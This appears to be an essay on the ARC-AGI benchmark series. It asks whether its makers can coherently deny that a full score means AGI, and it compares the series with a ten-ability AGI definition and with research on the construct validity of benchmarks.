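Hardly anyone can improve a state-of-the-art AI model, and most people never make a scientific discovery. ARC Prize says on its page about the series that "only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery", but this is true of humanity as a whole rather than of the typical person. A system that couldn't do these things would be like most of the people who tested version 3.

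A benchmark of this kind would therefore depart from the published rule and resemble those the makers used to criticise. When it launched version 2, ARC Prize (2025) complained that all other benchmarks test superhuman abilities or specialised "PhD++" skills, and presented its own as the only one to do the opposite. The makers' definition of AGI does allow such a test, because people can learn to do AI research. But someone who accepted Chollet's 2024 statement could say that the makers had run out of easy tasks and moved on to hard ones without admitting it. That charge of moving the goalposts would be much stronger than the one that followed o3.

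The makers might avoid it by testing more ordinary forms of both abilities. Ordinary people improve how they learn. Someone who has played nine unfamiliar games will probably approach the tenth more sensibly, and a benchmark could measure whether an AI system does too, if it can keep what it learned from one game to the next. Ordinary people also invent things all the time, such as games for their children or a way of fixing a shelf without the right screws. A test could give the player a few objects with simple rules and see what it invents with them.

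Invention is harder to score than a grid, which is right or wrong, or a game, which the player either wins or doesn't, because someone has to decide whether an invention is new and worthwhile. Human judges would disagree, and developers could train their systems against an automatic judge. Self-improvement is easier to score, because it only requires comparing later results with earlier ones. If the makers want a version 4 that keeps to their own rule, testing self-improvement is probably more practical than testing invention.

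### A fixed list of abilities instead

Another way to reach a sufficient condition is to list everything that general intelligence requires and test all of it. The list doesn't change when a system does well, which avoids accusations of moving the goalposts. Dan Hendrycks, Dawn Song and colleagues proposed such a list in October 2025 in *A Definition of AGI*, which defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

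They took their list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test results go together in people. It has ten abilities:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system qualifies as an AGI if it earns all 100. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories, because it couldn't keep learning from one conversation to the next. ARC-AGI mostly tests on-the-spot reasoning, so by this scheme even a perfect score would cover only about a tenth of what AGI requires.

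The total can be misleading because a system with full marks in nine abilities and none in long-term storage would score 90% but be useless for any job that takes several weeks to learn. The equal weights are also arbitrary, though they don't matter once a system has all 100 points.

Requiring all 100 points raises the same problem as the 85% threshold on ARC-AGI. A deaf adult would lose most of the points for auditory processing but is obviously a general intelligence. Few hearing adults would do well at everything on the list either. So a full score can't be necessary for general intelligence, even if it is sufficient.

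Full marks on the ten abilities would be sufficient for general intelligence only if the list is complete, and it may not be. Psychologists found these abilities by studying how people's results differ, so the list leaves out anything that everybody does about equally well. Knowing when a plan has stopped making sense might be an example. Nobody needs to test adults for this, but a machine could lack it and still get full marks.

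Developers can also prepare for a fixed list. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly describe abilities and give sample tasks instead of setting specific questions. This makes preparation harder but leaves more to the examiner's judgement.

ARC-AGI's makers look for the kind of ability that the psychologists' method would miss, one so common that people hardly notice it until a machine turns out to lack it. A fixed list could set the minimum a system must reach before anyone considers calling it an AGI, followed by a time-limited search for easy tasks to find whatever the list left out.

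## Whether a benchmark named for AGI can deny that passing means AGI

Chollet published his puzzles in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a name that described the contents and didn't mention AGI. Since the name changed to ARC-AGI, the makers have had to explain repeatedly that a system can pass the benchmark without being an AGI.

### How "AGI" got into the name

According to *ARC Prize 2024*, the makers renamed the benchmark ARC-AGI to avoid name collisions. One obvious collision was with the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, an unrelated set of school science questions also called ARC. In 2024, AI companies were reporting scores above 95% on that test, while the best score on ARC-AGI was 34%, so confusing the two would have been a serious mistake.

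The names of the early competitions did not include "AGI". The one in 2020 was the Abstraction and Reasoning Challenge, and Lab42 called its competitions in 2022 and 2023 ARCathons. The name ARC-AGI was in use by 11 June 2024, when ARC Prize announced its million-dollar competition. A video from three days later, listed in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Resources*, has the benchmark's code repository under the new name.

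The benchmark's makers now tend to write as if it had its current name from the start. ARC Prize's page about the series says that Chollet introduced the "Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence" in 2019. Another version of that page, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI*, closes the quotation marks before "for Artificial General Intelligence", which is more accurate.

The makers needed a longer name to avoid a name collision, but "ARC-Grids" would have worked too. The competition's announcement opened by saying that progress towards AGI had stalled, and the name "ARC-AGI" suited that campaign, so publicity probably played a part in the choice.

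But ARC was described as a general AI benchmark before "AGI" was added to its name. The repository's description, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v1 (ARC-AGI-1)*, includes a quotation that uses the old name and says ARC "can be seen as a general artificial intelligence benchmark", as a benchmark for programs that write programs, or as a psychometric intelligence test. The makers based the new name on the first of these three descriptions.

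### What the makers say it measures

The makers have also made large claims for the benchmark in their slogans and statements of purpose.

| Date | Where | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | ARC Prize, competition announcement | "the only AI eval which measures general intelligence" |
| October 2024 | ARC Prize, home page | "the only formal benchmark of AGI" |
| January 2025 | ARC Prize, title of a post | "a North Star for AGI" |
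| 2025 | *ARC-AGI-3*, preview web page | "The first eval that measures human-like intelligence in AI" |
| April 2026 | ARC Prize, post on human testing | "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." |
| April 2026 | *ARC-AGI-3*, technical paper | a leaderboard to help the public sense "how close frontier models are to human-level general intelligence" |
| Autumn 2026 | ARC Prize, page about the series | "the only AI benchmark that measures our progress towards general intelligence" |

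The line about the receipt fits the makers' logic best, though it sounds the boldest. The dataset shows that people can finish games that no AI system could finish at the time. To conclude that none of those systems was an AGI, the makers need to claim only that solving the games is necessary for AGI. Once Astra had come within a fraction of a percent of a full score, they could no longer use the dataset to show that AGI doesn't exist.

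The claims about measuring progress and closeness are harder to square with the denial.

### The charge of incoherence

Someone who thinks the makers contradict themselves could argue as follows:

1. A system's score on ARC-AGI measures its distance from AGI.
2. A full score means that there is no distance left.
3. A system with no distance left is an AGI.
4. So a system with a full score is an AGI.

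The makers deny the conclusion, so they have to reject a premise. They can't reject the third premise, which is true because of what "distance from AGI" means. Their stated purpose for the leaderboard commits them to something like the first, so that leaves the second premise to reject.

It is consistent to name a benchmark for AGI and deny that passing it means AGI, because a test can measure progress towards a goal without measuring all of it. Suppose a parent tracks a child's height with a one-metre measuring stick. For the first few years, the stick measures the child's progress towards adult height. When she reaches the top, it shows only that she is at least a metre tall, not that she has finished growing.

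But this reply weakens the first premise, because the score would measure progress over only part of the way to AGI. We know roughly how tall adults are, so we can say what share of the child's growth the stick covers, but nobody knows what share of the way to AGI any version of the benchmark covers. If each score measured distance from AGI, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 would have been nearly there by version 1, about two thirds of the way there by version 2 and nowhere near it by version 3.

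Chollet seems to have accepted this for version 1 in his January 2025 post, which Willison (2025) reproduces. He wrote that failing it signifies "a near-total inability to adapt" to unfamiliar situations. On that account, version 1 detects whether a system has any fluid intelligence but does not measure how much.

The makers could reply that their slogan describes the whole series, with each version taking over once the last is saturated. The series would then be like a school with an unknown number of years, where a third-year pupil is ahead of a second-year pupil but we can't say how close either is to finishing. This would support the claim that ARC-AGI measures progress, if progress just means moving forward. But the public still couldn't tell from the scores how close models are to general intelligence, except in the rough sense that a system that scores almost nothing still lacks something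 important.

The word "only" in the slogan is also doubtful, because ARC-AGI has had at least one rival since October 2025. That rival, the ten-ability scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, gives models a percentage score for AGI. ARC-AGI's makers may think it is a bad measure, but then they should claim to have the best benchmark rather than the only one.

### When the measure matches the definition

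There is a harder version of the objection that doesn't mention distance at all. It uses the makers' own definition of AGI, their own measure and their own report of a result:

1. An AGI is a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans.
2. Action efficiency on version 3 measures learning efficiency.
3. Astra surpassed the human baseline for action efficiency.
4. So Astra is an AGI.

The first premise is the definition on ARC Prize's page about the series. For the second, ARC Prize wrote in April 2026 that version 3 offers "the first formal measure of learning efficiency" in the series, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes action efficiency as a way to measure how close an AI is to human-level skill acquisition. The third comes from the September post, where ARC Prize wrote that Astra had "matched and surpassed human parity" by this measure. In the same post, ARC Prize declined to call Astra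 an AGI.

The makers might attack the second premise by arguing that counting actions leaves out everything a model absorbed in training, which Chollet's formal definition takes into account. By that standard, Astra may be a very inefficient learner that started the games with an enormous advantage from its training. This is a serious argument, but it would undermine the makers' own measure. They chose the action count because it allows a standardised comparison between people and machines. If that comparison can't show that Astra learns efficiently, it was never a good measure of learning efficiency. The makers didn't make this argument in September, when they called Astra's efficiency "a material milestone".

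Under the longer definition, an AGI can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The denial depends on the words "any skill". Astra has shown that it can learn one family of small games efficiently, but the definition requires the same for languages, trades, sciences and everything else that people learn. Once the first premise includes "any skill", it no longer follows that Astra is an AGI.

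### A limit of scope or a rescue

A sceptic could call this a rescue, meaning a qualification that someone adds or starts to stress because a result would otherwise prove them wrong.

The best case against the sceptic begins with Chollet's 2019 definition, in which intelligence is always efficiency "over a scope of tasks". The "general" in AGI must then refer to the width of the scope, and a result on small games can't establish efficiency over a much wider one. The technical paper also included the words "any skill" by April 2026, more than four months before Astra's launch. Even the short definition arguably implies them, just as saying that someone cooks as well as a professional chef implies that he can cook a wide range of dishes that well.

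The best case for calling the denial a rescue is that the makers repeatedly left the limit out of the pages most people would read. On the 2025 preview page for version 3, they wrote that we can declare AGI when a system learns as efficiently as humans. They also complained that static tests couldn't measure "the full spectrum of intelligence", which suggests that interactive ones could. They began their April 2026 post on human testing with "AGI is here when a system can learn like a human", then explained that an AI scoring 100% has beaten every level at or above the median human baseline. A reader who put those sentences together would expect the makers to announce AGI at 100%. The makers don't say in the post that the games cover only a small part of what humans learn.

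The makers drew a conclusion about AGI from the games when scores were low, but cited the games' narrowness when a score was high. This asymmetry doesn't support the rescue reading, although it may look suspicious. The word "any" makes it unavoidable, because lacking one skill is enough to rule a system out, but a system needs more than one acquired skill to qualify.

I think the claim that passing ARC-AGI does not mean AGI is better described as a principled limit that the benchmark's makers advertised badly. They held this position before they needed it, and it follows from their theory.

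However, if "any skill" is a real requirement, they should be able to say how a system could meet it, or at least name a skill that they expect Astra to learn less efficiently than a person. They have done neither. They could pick twenty ordinary skills that have nothing to do with grids, such as using an unfamiliar accounting program or playing a card game that somebody explains aloud, then measure how much practice beginners and AI systems need to reach the same standard. If AI systems needed no more practice than people for any of them, the denial would be harder to defend by citing "any skill" alone. Without tests of this kind, they can cite "any skill" to deny that a system is an AGI, whatever the system does.

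### Coherent but poorly labelled

ARC-AGI's makers can consistently deny that passing means AGI and still mislead people. In many countries, learner drivers must pass a written theory test before they take a practical one. It is clear from the name that the theory test covers only part of driving, so people understand that passing is necessary for a licence but not sufficient. If the authorities renamed it the Driver Test and called it the only measure of progress towards being a driver, every official statement about it could still be true, but some people would start driving before they were ready.

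Researchers call this a problem of *construct validity*, a term from psychology. A construct is something abstract, such as intelligence, that nobody can measure directly. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores are good evidence for claims about the construct.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no dataset can measure general ability. The title refers to a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything, and walks through rooms of oddly chosen objects to a door labelled "Everything Else", which leads outside. The paper's main examples are ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks. GLUE's creators asked colleagues for ideas, got 30 proposals, and narrowed them down partly by practical criteria such as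 licensing. Raji and colleagues argue that a high score on GLUE shows that a model can do those tasks, not that it understands language in general. Microsoft made a larger claim in January 2021, when it called its model's better-than-human score on GLUE's successor "an important milestone toward general AI".

Raji and colleagues' paper is about claims to general vision or language ability and expressly sets AGI aside, so its argument needs adapting before it applies to ARC-AGI. The paper says a serious test of general ability would choose its tasks systematically or with reference to a theory of cognition. This complaint applies only weakly, since ARC-AGI's makers did start from a theory. The objection that a finite set of tasks can't represent everything applies in full, because 135 games on a small grid can't stand in for all that humans learn. The makers acknowledge this when they list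 the benchmark's limits.

Raji and colleagues also warn that adding more tasks won't make a benchmark general. That warning would apply to ARC-AGI's successive versions if they were meant to cover everything, but their makers instead look for tasks that people can do and current AI can't. This is close to the adversarial testing that Raji and colleagues recommend as an alternative to general benchmarks. ARC-AGI is easier to defend as a series of searches for weaknesses in AI than as a measure of general intelligence, but its name and slogans present it as the latter.

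Such problems are common. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, started with 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024 and narrowed them down to 445 that introduced benchmarks for language models. A team of 29 experts then answered a fixed list of questions about each paper. They found that:

- 78.2% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested
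- 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure of it
- 32.4% compared the results with a human baseline
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area. The exact percentages are less certain than they look, because pairs of reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also excludes benchmarks that weren't peer reviewed, so it probably doesn't cover ARC-AGI.

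By these standards, ARC-AGI is better than most. Its makers define what they want to measure, keep some tasks hidden and test people on the same material. They are weaker on statistics, since the September post gives no margins of error for Astra's scores. They are weakest on Bean and colleagues' advice to state what a benchmark covers and what it leaves out. The makers did this in September 2026, after the high score, but it would have been more useful in the slogans.

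Bean and colleagues examine one example in detail, a set of school maths problems called GSM8K. They conclude that it is a generally valid test of school maths, but ask for more clarity when people extend the interpretation to logical reasoning. ARC-AGI-3 deserves a similar verdict. It seems to be a good test of how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar grid games, but problems arise when people extend the result to general intelligence.

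### Checking the name against other tests

The standard way to check whether a test measures the ability it is named for is to compare its results with those of other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that results from several tests of the same ability should rise and fall together, which psychologists call convergent validity. They should also differ from the results of tests of other abilities, which is discriminant validity. The paper's example is mathematical reasoning, where researchers can compare scores from many benchmarks.

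The simplest mathematical model treats each score as the sum of two parts:

score on a test = (weight × hidden ability) + part specific to that test

The weight measures how strongly the test depends on the ability, and the specific part covers everything else, including familiarity with the format and luck. Suppose three tests have equal weights and a new model gains 10 points on each. The simplest explanation is that the shared ability improved. If the model gains 50 points on one test and none on the others, most of the gain probably comes from that test's specific part or from an ability the others don't measure.

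This check requires other benchmarks that measure general intelligence, and if they exist, the "only" in ARC-AGI's slogan is false. If they don't, researchers have nothing to compare ARC-AGI's scores with and can't use the method to confirm that it measures what its name suggests. Early comparisons for Astra were mixed, with a huge gain on version 3 and hardly any on a broad index of other tests.

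In Park and Sowa (2024), *Arc Prize for AGI*, a mailing-list exchange from the day after the competition's launch, the computer scientist John Sowa called the competition "phony", arguing that nobody knows how to measure intelligence and that such tests measure only the ability to take tests. That goes too far. A score can be evidence of something beyond the test if it predicts performance elsewhere, and researchers can check whether it does. But Sowa is right that the makers can't assume that it does, as Chollet acknowledged in 2019.

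### How the press presented the test

Journalists mostly took the name at face value. In December 2024, shortly before o3's result, TechCrunch's *A test for AGI is closer to being solved* called ARC-AGI a "well-known test for artificial general intelligence". The headline continued "but it may be flawed", and the article reported that the test's makers blamed its design for the rising scores. McKay's headline, *The ARC Prize will Become a Nonprofit that Benchmarks AGI*, described the new foundation much as the foundation described itself.

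Some writers claimed more for the benchmark than its makers had. After the 2024 launch, the newsletter Signal to Noise's *NSA Joins the Conversation and New $1m AGI Prize* said that beating it would, for its creators at least, "mark the true moment that AGI was achieved". Chollet had denied this in an interview released on launch day, but that was a long podcast, and the benchmark's name was in the headlines.

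In a short item, Semafor promised a warning when AGI arrives and suggested that quickly rising scores could be a useful canary in the coalmine. Miners used canaries because the birds collapsed before the gas was strong enough to kill a person. A canary therefore gives notice of something that hasn't happened yet, which fits a test whose makers treat a high score as a sign of progress. A warning that AGI has arrived would instead require a sufficient test, which the makers say they don't have.

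The makers wanted publicity, though they can't control headlines and aren't to blame for every exaggeration. In September 2024, ARC Prize listed TIME, Reuters and New Scientist among the publications that had mentioned ARC-AGI, and reported that more than half a million people had seen its results for OpenAI's o1 models. They can expect most of an audience that size to see little more than the name and a number.

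### The name as a research direction

The best defence of the name is that it gives research a direction. In the full name, the corpus is *for* artificial general intelligence, which could mean it's a tool for people trying to build one. The Decoder's *$1 million ARC Prize aims to refocus researchers on general AI research* reported in 2024 that Chollet's goal was to steer the field back towards AGI and away from systems that memorise patterns. In January 2025, he and Knoop wrote that they were trying "to inspire progress by promoting this gap in basic human capability". The phrase "North Star" also fits, since sailors steered by the star without expecting to reach it.

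Some evidence supports the defence. By the end of the first year, ARC Prize knew of at least seven well-funded startups that had shifted their priorities to work on the benchmark. Fewer might have done so if ARC Prize had presented the contest as one about abstraction and reasoning in coloured grids.

Fei-Fei Li, who led the work on ImageNet, also called large-scale object recognition the "north star" of her field, and Raji and colleagues use ImageNet as a prime example of a benchmark that people mistook for the goal. The more researchers a benchmark guides, the more damage it does if it points them in a slightly wrong direction.

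The defence that the name states a direction also covers only some of what the makers have said. ARC Prize listed three goals when it launched the competition. The first was to get more people to work on frontier AGI research, and the third was to solve the benchmark and learn something about intelligence. A name that states a direction serves both. But the second goal was to popularise "an objective measure of AGI progress", and the defence doesn't support that claim, because a benchmark can point towards AGI without measuring how close the field has come to it.

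Renaming the benchmark now would cause confusion of its own, because hundreds of papers and years of scores use the current name. Adding one sentence next to every leaderboard score would be easier. For version 3, the sentence could say that a score of 100% means a system learned a set of unfamiliar grid games at least as efficiently as a typical person who finished them, and that the games don't test language, physical work, dealing with other people or open-ended goals.
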